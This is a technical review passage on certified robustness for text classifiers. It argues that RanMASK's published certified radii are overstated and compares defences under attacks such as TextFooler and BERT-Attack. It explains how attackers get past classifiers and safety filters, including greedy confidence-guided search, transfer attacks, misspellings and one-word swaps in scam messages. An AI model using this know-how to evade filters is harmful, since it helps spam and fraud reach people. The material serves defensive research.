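A simple model shows when the ceiling stops being the main limit. Suppose a text with two possible labels contains m clue words, and the base classifier chooses the right label whenever at least one clue is visible. Variants with no visible clue split evenly between the labels. The gap is then 1 − ρ^m, and a radius of d requires

ρ^d > (1 + ρ^m) / 2

| Words hidden | Ceiling | Radius with 6 clues | Radius with 20 clues | Radius with 100 clues |
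|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 99% | 68 | 2 | 9 | 37 |

With 100 clues, the ceiling is the only limit up to 95%, much as it is for spam. With six clues, heavier masking doesn't help. The radius in this model is always below m/2, because 1 + ρ^m is at least 2ρ^(m/2). No defence could do better, since an attacker who reverses half the clues leaves the text evenly balanced between the two labels.

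A radius close to m/2 would also require many more random variants. With 20 clues and 99% of the words hidden, the top label gets only 59% of the votes. Certifying nine changes would then take roughly 30,000 variants, because with 5,000 the sampling error is larger than the remaining margin.

The model is too simple to predict actual radii, because real clues differ in strength and can conflict. But CERT-ED's results with 99% of the words deleted show the same limit. The ceiling on the radius is 68, but the median is 6 on IMDB, 16 on SatNews and 19 on LUN. Accuracy drops to 68.02%, 85.81% and 86.89% respectively. On IMDB, going from 90% to 99% deletion raises the median radius from 2 to 6 but lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

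### Newer methods and the ceiling

A more recent method appears to raise the ceiling. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) hides words, replaces them with similar words and discards variants outside the largest cluster of similar meanings. Its certificate requires the gap to exceed 2γΔ, where γ measures how stable the replacements are. If γ were one half, a unanimous vote would certify changes to almost the whole text. But the theorem only places γ between 0 and 1, and by the knapsack argument no value below 1 is safe for every classifier.

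CluCERT's noise also lacks the overlap that masking has. It replaces a hidden word with one of that word's own synonyms, so the replacement depends on the hidden word. For example, "movie" may become "film" and "gravel" may become "stones". The sets of possible results for two unrelated words may share nothing, so their overlap can be 0, as in SAFER.

The vote filter is another problem because Δ limits changes in the vote over all variants, not over a selected cluster. The certified radius also counts changes to a shortened version of the text, in which a language model has kept only the most important words. One change to the original might lead the model to select several different words. CluCERT may raise the vote share and resist many attacks, but its formula doesn't establish a larger any-word radius for the original text.

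Chen and colleagues stay within the standard framework and report small radii. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, they certified a safety filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 arbitrary token replacements. They certified a filter based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 replacements, but the attacker could change only tokens in a fixed region added to the text. Because the two filters use different models, we can't tell from these figures how much restricting the attacker to one region increases the radius.

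AdaptDel makes better use of long texts. Huang and colleagues report that AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ increase the mean certified radius by an average of over 50% compared with RanMASK and CERT-ED. The ceiling at each deletion rate is still there, but longer texts have higher rates. In their experiments, AdaptDel deletes words from a text of length ℓ at the rate

ψ = max( p_min, 1 − k/ℓ )

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is the number of words the classifier sees on average in a long text. Huang and colleagues set k to (1 − p_min) times the average text length, rounded down. For emails that average 228 words and a minimum rate of 90%, k is 22.

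An 800-word email would then have a deletion rate of 97.25%. Replacing words doesn't change the length or the rate, so the ceiling for replacements would be 24 words, compared with 6 at a fixed rate of 90%. The classifier would still receive about 22 words, roughly as many as it receives from an average email. A 100-word email would stay at the minimum rate, where the ceiling is 6.

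## Whether the published any-word radii are proved

Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certifies more than half of AGNEWS stories against any change to five words, and more than half of SST2 sentences against any change to two. Their proof doesn't support either figure. They estimate the proof's factor β as if the attacker changed words at random. Their printed procedure also returns a radius at least one word larger than the last radius that passed its test.

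### What β measures

RanMASK's theorem states that changing d words lowers the vote share of label c by at most βΔ. As before, Δ is the probability that a variant shows at least one of d changed words. The new factor is

β = P( f gives c to a variant of X, given that the variant shows at least one changed position )

The theorem is correct. An attack can only remove votes the label already has, so variants that f misclassified before the attack can't lower the label's share further. If 40% of the variants show a changed word and f labeled 80% of those correctly before the attack, the share can fall by at most 0.32 instead of 0.4. Levine and Feizi's bound is the case β = 1.

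β equals 1 if f is right on every variant that shows a changed word, although Zeng and colleagues write that β is "always positive and far less than 1 by its definition". They also describe β as the chance that the classifier recovers when masking removes some of the attacker's words, but β is defined on variants of the original text, so it doesn't measure how f handles the altered text. A high β is bad for the defender, because more of the votes the attacker can affect are correct.

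### Random positions and chosen positions

The value of β depends on which words the attacker changes. To estimate it, Zeng and colleagues draw 200 random sets of positions for each text. For each set, they generate 10,000 variants, discard those that hide every position in the set, and calculate how often f gives the right label to the rest. They then average the results over the 200 sets.

They compare these averages with the ordinary vote shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With enough changed words, the divergence is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ on AGNEWS and 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ on SST2. They therefore substitute the vote share p_A for β in all their experiments. The 2021 preprint by Zeng and colleagues makes the same substitution.

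The two numbers would agree for any classifier. For example, suppose a three-word text has one word visible in each variant, and f is right when that word is the first or second and wrong when it is the third. The vote share is 2/3. β is 1 if the attacker changes the first or second word and 0 if the attacker changes the third, so its average is also 2/3.

The same holds for longer texts. Every variant shows the same number of words, so a random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with any of them. Averaging over random sets therefore gives each variant equal weight, as the ordinary vote does. The measured divergence comes only from sampling error, and it would be just as small for a classifier that relied on a single word.

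An attacker chooses the positions, so a proof needs the largest β over all sets of d positions. That maximum is at least the average, p_A, so p_A is the most optimistic value it could have. The vote share also can't rule out β = 1 when RanMASK's test passes. Passing requires p_A × (1 − Δ) to exceed one half, so p_A must be above one half and Δ below it. This means f labels more than half of the variants correctly and fewer than half show a changed word, so f could have labelled all of the changed ones correctly.

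### A certified prediction that one word overturns

Consider a 25-word review with 11 words visible in each variant and a vote share of 0.90 for "positive". One changed word is visible in 11/25 of the variants, so Δ = 0.44. With β = p_A, the test gives

0.90 − 0.90 × 0.44 = 0.504

This is above one half, so RanMASK certifies the review against one change.

Suppose the review contains "intact" and the classifier relies on it. The classifier is right on all the variants that show "intact", which make up 44% of the total. The other 56% hide the word, but the classifier uses the rest of the review to get most of these right, which adds 46% of the total. It is therefore right on 90% of all variants, as required.

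The attacker replaces "intact" with "untouched", the swap that fooled BERT in Zeng and colleagues' example. If the classifier answers "negative" whenever it sees "untouched", "positive" is left with only the 46 percentage points from variants that hide the word. The smoothed prediction changes to "negative", although RanMASK had certified "positive". With β = 1, the test gives 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46, so the prediction is not certified.

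The estimation procedure wouldn't reveal the problem. "Intact" has a β of 1, but the other 24 words average 0.896, so the average over all 25 is exactly 0.90.

This example uses exact vote shares. With 5,000 sampled variants, the test would not pass, because the sampling error is larger than the margin of 0.004. At a slightly higher vote share, the test can pass when it should not. If the classifier is right on 48 of the 56 points, the share is 0.92. With 4,600 correct votes out of 5,000, the test gives about 0.51 and passes, but the same replacement lowers the true share to 0.48.

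The next table shows the effect on the earlier example of a 40-word text with four words visible, ignoring sampling error.

| Vote share | Radius with β = 1 | Radius with β = p_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

The substitution matters little when the vote is nearly unanimous, because p_A is then close to 1. It matters more for uncertain predictions, and in the last row it produces a certificate even though the vote share does not support one.

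Zeng and colleagues' examples of short texts mix the two rules. For a three-word text with one word visible, they say that certifying one change requires a vote share above 0.83. That is the threshold for β = 1, while β = p_A would give 0.75. For a five-word text, their thresholds are 0.62 with one word visible and 0.83 with two, which follow from β = p_A. The proved thresholds are 0.70 and 0.90.

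### A sound way to use β

The theorem could still support larger radii than β = 1 allows. The quantity p_A − βΔ is the share of all variants that hide every changed word and get the right label. A defender could estimate this share for every set of d positions and issue a certificate only if the smallest share exceeds one half.

Certifying a 25-word review against one changed word requires checking only 25 shares, and one sample of variants can serve for all of them. In the example, the share for "intact" is 0.46, so the review would correctly get no certificate under this test. If the classifier relied equally on all the words, every share would be 0.504, and a large enough sample could prove a radius of 1.

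Five changed words in a 38-word story can occupy 501,942 different sets of positions, and the proof must hold for all of them at once. With 5,000 variants, dividing a 5% error probability equally among these sets would raise the sampling allowance from about 0.012 to about 0.037. That may still be worthwhile when no small group of words dominates the vote. Apart from the extra sampling error, the resulting radius would lie between the two columns of the table.

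### The last step of the printed procedure

The second problem is in the loop that searches for the radius. As printed, the procedure starts at d = 0 and tests whether the lower bound on p_A, minus βΔ, exceeds one half. If so, it adds 1 to d and tests again. If not, it stops and returns d.

Suppose the test passes for 0, 1, 2 and 3 changes and fails for 4. The procedure stops at d = 4 and returns 4, but the largest number of changes that passed is 3. The procedure described in the paper's text also returns the value of d at which the test fails. The pseudocode can also be read so that the loop and the instruction inside it each add 1. In that case, the procedure tests only even values and can return a radius two words too large.

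The released code could differ from the printed procedure, but the published medians suggest it has the same error. The table compares these medians with the largest radius that RanMASK's condition allows for a 38-word story, even with a unanimous vote. That length fits the published results, where one word is 2.6% of the median text at a masking rate of 40%. The last column shows the medians from the rerun in *CERT-ED*.

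| Words hidden | Published median | Largest radius allowed | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0 | – |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | – |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | – |
| 65% | 2 | 1 | – |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | – |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | – |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 4 | 3 | – |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 | 4 |

At the first eight masking rates, the published median is one word above the limit. The clearest case is 40%, where a changed word is visible in about 60% of the variants. Even a label that had every vote before the attack is guaranteed only about 40% of them afterward, so RanMASK can't certify a single change for a story of any length in the dataset. Rounding the number of visible words moves the limit slightly for some lengths at other rates, but it can't explain the published median of 1 at 40%.

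The published medians at 80%, 90% and 95% are each one higher than the rerun's medians of 2, 4 and 4. The two groups trained their own classifiers, so this consistent difference could be partly a coincidence. But the difference and the impossible values at lower rates together make a counting error the most likely explanation.

The SST2 results show the same pattern. The published median radius is 1 at masking rates from 20% to 60%, and 2 at 70% and 80%. At a 20% masking rate, a changed word is visible in about 80% of the variants, so the proved radius must be 0.

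This also affects the classifiers that Zeng and colleagues chose for their attack experiments. They hid 30% of the words on SST2 and IMDB, and 15% on SNLI, a task in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. They say they tuned the rates for IMDB and SNLI to maximize the median certified radius. At these rates, RanMASK can't certify even one changed word, so its results there apply only to the attacks they ran.

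### What remains of the published radii

If the printed procedure produced the published medians, the largest radius that passed the test is one word smaller than the published one, and a typical text's vote share can be bounded from it. For a 38-word story with 90% of its words hidden, a published radius of 5 would mean that the test with β = p_A passed at 4 changes and failed at 5, which requires a vote share between about 0.80 and 0.90. With β = 1, the test requires a share above 0.79 to pass at 3 changes and above 0.87 to pass at 4, so the proved radius would be 3 or 4.

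The same calculation gives the following ranges, ignoring sampling error and treating every story as 38 words long and every SST2 sentence as 20.

| Dataset and masking rate | Published median | After correcting the count | With β = 1 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS, 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| AGNEWS, 90% | 5 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| AGNEWS, 95% | 5 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| SST2, 70% | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| SST2, 80% | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

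RanMASK therefore still has a useful any-word certificate for news topic classification, but the proved radius is three or four words rather than the published five. On SST2, the proved median radius may be zero.

Zeng and colleagues also credit their tighter bound for certifying changes to a larger share of the input than Levine and Feizi did. They certify changes to five words, or 11.62% of the text, in AGNEWS stories, which average 43 words by their count. Levine and Feizi certified changes to 8 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, or 1.02%. Most of this difference comes from the length of the input, since even three words out of 43 would be 7%. Δ depends mainly on the share of the input hidden and the number of changes, so a short text and a large image can have similar radii that represent very different percentages.

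They also claim that RanMASK's certificate can cover inserted words if one adds a blank token to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word. The padded and attacked texts then have equal length, and a certificate can show that they get the same label. But the padded text isn't the one the user wrote, so the claim also needs a proof, which the theorem doesn't provide, that adding blanks doesn't change the classifier's answer.

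### The factor in later work

*CERT-ED* gives the sample sizes and confidence level for its rerun but not the value of β, which could affect its comparison between masking and deletion. On AGNEWS, RanMASK's median radius is one word larger than that of CERT-ED's deletion method at rates of 90% and 95%. The formula for deletion has no β, so only RanMASK's medians could change. If the rerun used β = p_A for masking, switching to β = 1 would reduce RanMASK's median to 3 or 4 at 90% and to 2 or 3 at 95%, which could remove its lead. If the rerun already used β = 1, the reported medians need no change.

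With two labels, CluCERT's condition is RanMASK's with β replaced by γ, the factor discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute their theorem to Levine and Feizi, whose bound has no such factor. CluCERT's printed procedure returns the largest number of changes that passes the test, so it avoids the counting error.

Their theorem is a stronger claim than RanMASK's because it also limits how much a label can gain, while RanMASK's β limits only losses. A rival label may have no votes on the original text and then get the vote of every variant that shows a changed word. Its gain is then Δ, so even a correctly calculated β couldn't justify a limit below Δ.

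CluCERT's radii with γ = 1 depend on the vote shares behind each certificate, but they can't be larger than the published ones.

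## Whether attackers keep to synonyms, and whether the right label survives

A proved radius is useful only if real attacks fall inside the attack set and the original label is still correct for the texts in that set. Supporters of any-word certificates doubt that attackers keep to a list of synonyms, while supporters of synonym lists doubt that a text keeps its label when any word may change. Experiments provide evidence on both points, but the way a smoothed classifier reports its confidence distorts some of the results.

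### Where attack programs look for words

The attack programs described earlier do not share a list of replacement words. TextFooler uses word vectors, BERT-Attack uses a language model, and DeepWordBug uses misspellings. BAE-I and Clare can insert words, which takes a text outside even the any-word attack set. *CERT-ED* also mentions programs that paraphrase whole sentences, typically with a language model. A paraphrase can easily change more words than any of the certified radii allow.

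Even programs that look for synonyms use different thresholds for what counts as one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler accepts a replacement if the cosine similarity between the two word vectors is at least 0.5, while the genetic attack requires 0.75. SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, requires 0.8 for its synonym lists. It processes its vectors further, so the thresholds aren't exactly comparable, but its lists probably leave out many of TextFooler's candidates.

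Zeng and colleagues say TextFooler uses GloVe vectors, while Morris and colleagues say it uses counter-fitted vectors. GloVe vectors would let in more antonyms as replacements.

Researchers wrote all these programs to test classifiers. The programs show that an attacker can easily choose replacement words outside any given list, but not how often spammers or other real attackers do so.

### SAFER and RanMASK under the same attacks

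Zeng and colleagues attacked SAFER and RanMASK on AGNEWS, with BERT as the base classifier and 100 random variants of the text for each prediction. They combined the outputs for these variants in two ways. Under voting, each variant contributes one vote for a label. Under averaging, the classifier takes the mean of the raw scores that the network gives each label, so a confident output counts for more than an uncertain one.

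The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| SAFER, votes | 78.6% | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| SAFER, averaged scores | 26.1% | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| RanMASK with 90% hidden, votes | 51.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| RanMASK with 90% hidden, averaged scores | 47.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| RanMASK with 5% hidden, votes | 68.6% | 63.0% | 77.1% |
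| RanMASK with 5% hidden, averaged scores | 13.2% | 25.6% | 23.4% |

With votes, SAFER beats RanMASK with 90% hidden by 27 points under TextFooler. With averaged scores, it loses by 21 points.

RanMASK with a 5% masking rate is a useful control because a changed word is visible in about 95% of the variants, so it can't certify even one change. With votes, its accuracy under attack is still close to SAFER's, but most of this apparent robustness disappears with averaged scores. SAFER also does as well against misspellings, which its certificate doesn't cover, as against TextFooler. So high accuracy under these attacks doesn't show that SAFER's synonym lists are protecting it.

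### Why voting hides the attacker's signal

TextFooler and DeepWordBug search greedily. They first estimate each word's importance from changes in the classifier's confidence, then alter the most important words one at a time. At each step they keep the alteration that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

Suppose the attacker tests "football" and "fall" in a sports story by removing each in turn. With averaging, removing "football" might lower the raw score for "sports" from 6.0 to 4.5, while removing "fall" leaves it at 6.0, so the attacker learns to focus on "football". With voting, all 100 variants might still get the label "sports" in both tests. The confidence stays at 100%, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either word and may give up before finding a damaging combination.

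The votes give the attacker the least information when the variants agree. Zeng and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the vote shares, which is zero for a unanimous vote. Over 1,000 AGNEWS texts, the average was 0.006 for SAFER at the start of the TextFooler attack, roughly what would result if a single variant dissented in one text out of ten and every other vote was unanimous. For RanMASK, the average was 0.025 with 5% of the words hidden and 0.587 with 90% hidden, so heavy masking gives the attacker a more informative signal.

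This explains an odd pattern in RanMASK's results. With averaged scores, accuracy under attack generally rises with the masking rate and is highest at 90%. With votes, accuracy falls steeply as the masking rate goes from 5% to 30%, then rises again. A developer who used votes and tuned the masking rate against these attacks might choose 5%, a rate at which RanMASK cannot prove any robustness.

An attacker can get around a flat vote by changing more than one word at a time, which Zeng and colleagues say significantly lowers SAFER's accuracy. The attacker could also use a search that needs only the final label. An attacker with a copy of the base classifier could search using its raw scores and then submit the result to the voting system. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for research and votes for deployed systems.

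Certificates depend on the voting rule but not on what the attacker can see, so a flat vote neither strengthens nor weakens them. A proof about vote shares doesn't carry over to an average of raw scores, because raw scores have no fixed upper limit and one altered variant could outweigh many unchanged ones. SAFER's 26.1% therefore doesn't contradict any certificate.

### Whether the shared synonym table helped SAFER

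Zeng and colleagues also call the comparison unfair because SAFER used the same synonym table as TextFooler. SAFER's base classifier trains on random replacements from its table, so when the table is shared, it trains on the words the attacker will use. The shared table also puts TextFooler's replacements within the set of attacks that SAFER certifies against.

The averaged scores show little sign of this advantage. Compared with no defence, SAFER raises accuracy by 20.5 points under TextFooler, 12.7 under BERT-Attack and 15.3 under DeepWordBug. RanMASK with 90% hidden raises it by 41.7, 22.0 and 23.0 points. If the shared table mattered much, SAFER's gain should be largest relative to RanMASK's under TextFooler, but it is about half of RanMASK's there, the lowest ratio of the three. This is weak evidence because the attacks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would give SAFER a different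 table and run TextFooler again.

### How RanMASK compares with ordinary training

In a wider set of experiments, Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa as the base classifier and compared RanMASK with four ways of training on altered texts or altered word vectors. The table gives accuracy under attack with no defence and with the voting version of RanMASK.

| Dataset and masking rate | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
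|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS, 90% | 15.8% → 55.1% | 26.7% → 41.1% | 33.0% → 57.5% |
| SST2, 30% | 5.4% → 12.9% | 6.2% → 11.4% | 17.0% → 27.5% |
| IMDB, 30% | 0.5% → 18.0% | 0.0% → 17.0% | 48.5% → 66.0% |
| SNLI, 15% | 3.9% → 21.5% | 0.6% → 5.8% | 4.2% → 23.0% |

On SST2, masking the words that a language model finds least likely raises the three figures to 23.4%, 22.8% and 41.7%. Zeng and colleagues say they tested 1,000 texts from each dataset, but every accuracy in the IMDB results is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests they tested only 200 texts there. If so, differences of a few points on IMDB could be due to chance.

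On AGNEWS, RanMASK's lead over adding attacked texts to the training data depends partly on voting. That method gives accuracies of 23.7%, 39.1% and 49.7% under the three attacks. RanMASK with votes is more accurate under all three, but with averaged scores it reaches 42.7%, 30.0% and 45.4%, which is higher only under TextFooler.

### Insertions and the number of queries

*CERT-ED* reports attacks on RanMASK and its own deletion method. The tests use 1,000 texts from each dataset, with 90% of the words hidden or deleted. The attacker sees the classifier's confidence, which is again the share of 100 votes. Each cell gives accuracy under attack for RanMASK, then for CERT-ED.

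| Dataset | Clare | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS | 77.3% / 67.9% | 79.6% / 78.1% | 45.1% / 54.4% | 48.5% / 56.1% | 47.7% / 56.9% |
| IMDB | 85.5% / 82.3% | 81.9% / 71.1% | 52.4% / 55.3% | 53.0% / 54.0% | 45.9% / 49.9% |
| Spam-assassin | 95.4% / 95.2% | 96.0% / 94.9% | 93.5% / 94.7% | 93.9% / 95.5% | 92.1% / 94.3% |
| LUN | 93.8% / 95.3% | 96.4% / 96.6% | 88.8% / 92.4% | 90.5% / 93.9% | 90.5% / 93.3% |
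| SatNews | 91.2% / 93.2% | 91.2% / 91.7% | 74.5% / 83.3% | 80.7% / 83.5% | 80.8% / 81.8% |

CERT-ED does better than RanMASK under every attack that replaces or misspells words. Surprisingly, RanMASK does better on three of the five datasets under Clare and BAE-I (the first two columns). Both attacks can insert words, which CERT-ED's certificates cover and RanMASK's don't.

The ten-minute limit on each attack may explain part of this, because an attack that ran out of time counted as a success for the defence. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK because it processes shorter texts, so an attacker can try more changes in the same time. On AGNEWS, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. A fair comparison would allow the attacker the same number of queries against each defence.

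On SatNews, every Clare attack on both defences timed out, so the 91.2% and 93.2% reported there are the accuracies on unaltered text.

A separate experiment ran each attack on an undefended classifier and submitted the successful texts to the defended ones, which avoids both the time limit on the defended system and the problem of flat votes. On AGNEWS, RanMASK classified 90.8% of the TextFooler texts correctly and CERT-ED 89.7%, compared with 48.5% and 56.1% under direct attack. Texts that exploit one classifier's weaknesses often fail against another, so transferred texts alone are not a hard test of a defence.

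### When the correct label changes

Certificates guard against a classifier changing its answer when the correct label stays the same. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an input that exploits this mistake an invariance-based adversarial example. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and the classifier still labels it positive, the changed text is such an example.

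Their argument starts with the distance that defines the attack set. For the distance to match the task, every text with the same correct label as the original must be closer to the original than any text with a different label. Hamming distance does not meet this condition. "A bad film" is one word change from "a good film", while "a great movie" is two changes away, so any radius that includes "a great movie" also includes "a bad film".

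Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance and one labelled example from each category, one could classify any text correctly by copying the label of the nearest example, because the example from the right category would always be the nearest.

A synonym list can leave out many texts with the correct label, as long as it allows none with a different one. That is easier than drawing the whole boundary between the categories, but someone still has to check that every allowed combination of words keeps the label.

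### A certified image classifier that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST digits. To turn an image of an 8 into a 3, for example, their program finds the most similar 3 in the training data, rotates or shifts it to fit, and copies over part of the difference. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

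One of the classifiers had a certified accuracy of 87% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it covered images that had become different digits.

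In a second version of the attack, the program could change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It changed the human label for 55 of 100 digits, and the median successful attack altered 25 pixels. Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius of only 8 pixels for the same dataset, so their certificates probably cover few images whose human label has changed. In text, replacing a single word can be enough to change the human label.

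Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that tidy datasets contain clues that predict the label without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to an image barely affect that number. A classifier can score well using such clues and still miss the change that turns an 8 into a 3. Tramèr and colleagues found that training with rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

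### What a reversible label does to the radius

For any-word certificates, a simple argument limits the damage. Suppose two texts have different correct labels and differ at m positions, and the classifier gets both right with certified radii r₁ and r₂. If r₁ + r₂ were at least m, some text between the two would lie inside both attack sets and would need both labels. Therefore

r₁ + r₂ ≤ m − 1

"I really like the movie" and "I really hate the movie" differ by one word, so if a classifier labels both correctly, both certified radii must be 0. If the first had a radius of 1, the classifier would have to label the second as positive too. When two texts differ at five positions and the classifier gives them different labels, their radii can add up to at most 4.

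People can measure m for real texts by finding the smallest edit that reverses the label. Tramèr and colleagues cite Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who asked people to make such edits to documents. Each pair of original and edited documents would directly limit the radii that an accurate classifier could have.

### RanMASK's condition on meaning

Zeng and colleagues try to exclude such texts by definition. They write κ(X, X′) for one or more measures of how noticeable the change from X to X′ is, and require each to stay below a limit ε. If human readers would choose a different label for X′, or can't decide on one, X′ doesn't count as an adversarial example. The condition appears again in the theorem that gives the certified radius.

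The proof doesn't assume that attackers keep to synonyms. It depends on how often a variant hides every changed word. That frequency doesn't involve κ or ε, so the proof works equally well for "like" and "hate".

The condition limits which texts the theorem covers, but it doesn't change what the classifier does. A prediction with a valid radius of 1 stays the same after any single replacement, whether or not the altered text counts as an attack under the definition.

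Supporters of any-word certificates can reply that the larger attack set does no harm. It includes every way of replacing up to d words that keeps the text's meaning, so the certificate protects against all of those changes. The attacker also gains nothing by changing "like" to "hate", since the review would then deserve a different label. On this view, the attack set includes "hate" only because excluding it would require a reliable measure of meaning.

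The reply is correct about protection, but it leaves out attackers who want the classifier to keep its old answer. Suppose a filter labels "Your bank will never ask for your password" as harmless, with a certified radius of 1. A scammer can change "never" to "now", and the certificate guarantees that the filter will let the new message through. A one-sided filter, like the low-threshold filters discussed earlier, avoids this by certifying only harmful messages.

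An honest user may also write a negative review that is one word away from a certified positive one, and the classifier will get it wrong. The reply doesn't help with texts that keep their meaning but have more than d changes. Protecting such texts is the main reason for using synonym lists.

### Human judgements of synonym attacks

People who favor synonym lists also make a factual claim, that replacements from a list preserve the label. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the genetic attack, supports this claim with a human study. Participants still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

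Morris and colleagues object to asking judges whether texts are similar, because two sentences that differ by a few words may look similar and still mean different things. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and set 4 as the minimum for success. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the genetic attack 2.70. The texts came from successful attacks on IMDB reviews and, for TextFooler only, on Yelp reviews and single sentences from film reviews.

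Some of the changes are severe, as when TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Judges shown a mix of original and altered film-review sentences identified which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

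These ratings don't directly show that the labels changed. "A surprisingly sappy ride" means something different from "a surprisingly romantic ride", but a review that contains it might still be positive overall. A certificate requires only that substitutions preserve the correct label. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which uses human judgements and automatic measures, concludes that most attacks produce unnatural language and don't properly preserve the original label.

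The low rating for the genetic attack may also overstate the problem with certified lists, because the fixed attack set of Jia and colleagues rules out the repeated swaps that the original program allows. Ratings of texts drawn from that set would measure the problem better.

### What happens when the synonyms are good

Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that would produce changes human judges would accept. They kept the same search method but raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between vectors for the whole texts, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error.

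| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The classifier was a BERT model without any defence, so most of the attack's earlier success had depended on replacements that readers wouldn't accept as synonyms. The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

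Within the strict limits, Morris and colleagues also tried the genetic algorithm on the film-review sentences. It used more than 160 times as many queries but raised the attack success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Neither search is exhaustive, so a better one might find more attacks, and a certificate could still be worth having.

A strict synonym list probably preserves the right label, but an undefended classifier already withstands most known attacks that keep to such a list. Attacks are much more dangerous with a loose list, though some of the texts it allows may deserve a new label. SAFER's threshold of 0.8 lies between TextFooler's 0.5 and the 0.9 that satisfied human judges. Nobody has shown that a reader would accept every combination of words SAFER allows, so a certificate covering all of them could have the same fault as RanMASK's.

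The same experiments also weaken the assumption that attackers change only a few words. On the film-review sentences, TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words on average, or nearly four words in a 20-word sentence. The strict version changed 11.1%, or about two. For the film-review sentences in SST2, Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of two words at best, but the counting error described earlier probably lowers the radius they prove to one or zero.

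### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

All these human studies assume that an attacker wants readers not to notice the changes. Yangyi Chen and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* A spammer needs the message to get past the filter and the reader to understand the offer. Odd wording and obvious misspellings may put off a few customers, but the message can still do both. Similarly, someone spreading false news needs readers to understand the claim, but doesn't need them to think the article is unedited.

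Morris and colleagues likewise say that the right limits depend on the situation. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who download an illegal document may know that someone has altered it and not care, as long as they can still read it.

An attacker such as a spammer has no reason to prefer close synonyms, which supports the any-word side's objection to lists. A spammer can also write "m0vie" twenty times instead of once and add a paragraph of harmless text at the end, which counts against a small limit on the number of changes.

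Following a recommendation by Yangyi Chen and colleagues, *CERT-ED* includes tests on detecting spam and unreliable news, because attackers have more to gain from fooling those detectors than from fooling a classifier of film reviews or news topics.

### Labels that depend on one word

Spam is also a more suitable task for any-word certificates. A message that advertises a product usually does so in many words, and replacing one of them seldom makes it legitimate. If the attacker changes so much that the message no longer sells anything, the attack has failed. Most texts within a small certified radius of a spam message are therefore still spam. The same isn't true of messages that start out harmless, as the password example shows.

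Sentiment can depend on a single adjective or on the word "not", especially in a short sentence. One word can also decide the label in natural language inference, the task in SNLI. "A man is sleeping" may follow from a description of a photograph, while "A man is running" contradicts it. For these tasks, a radius of one or two words can easily include texts with a different correct label. The risk is lower for long IMDB reviews, where changing two words rarely reverses the overall opinion.

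The attack results fit this distinction. Under the three attacks that replace or misspell words, RanMASK keeps at least 92% accuracy on spam but only 46% to 53% on IMDB, although texts in the two datasets have almost the same average length.

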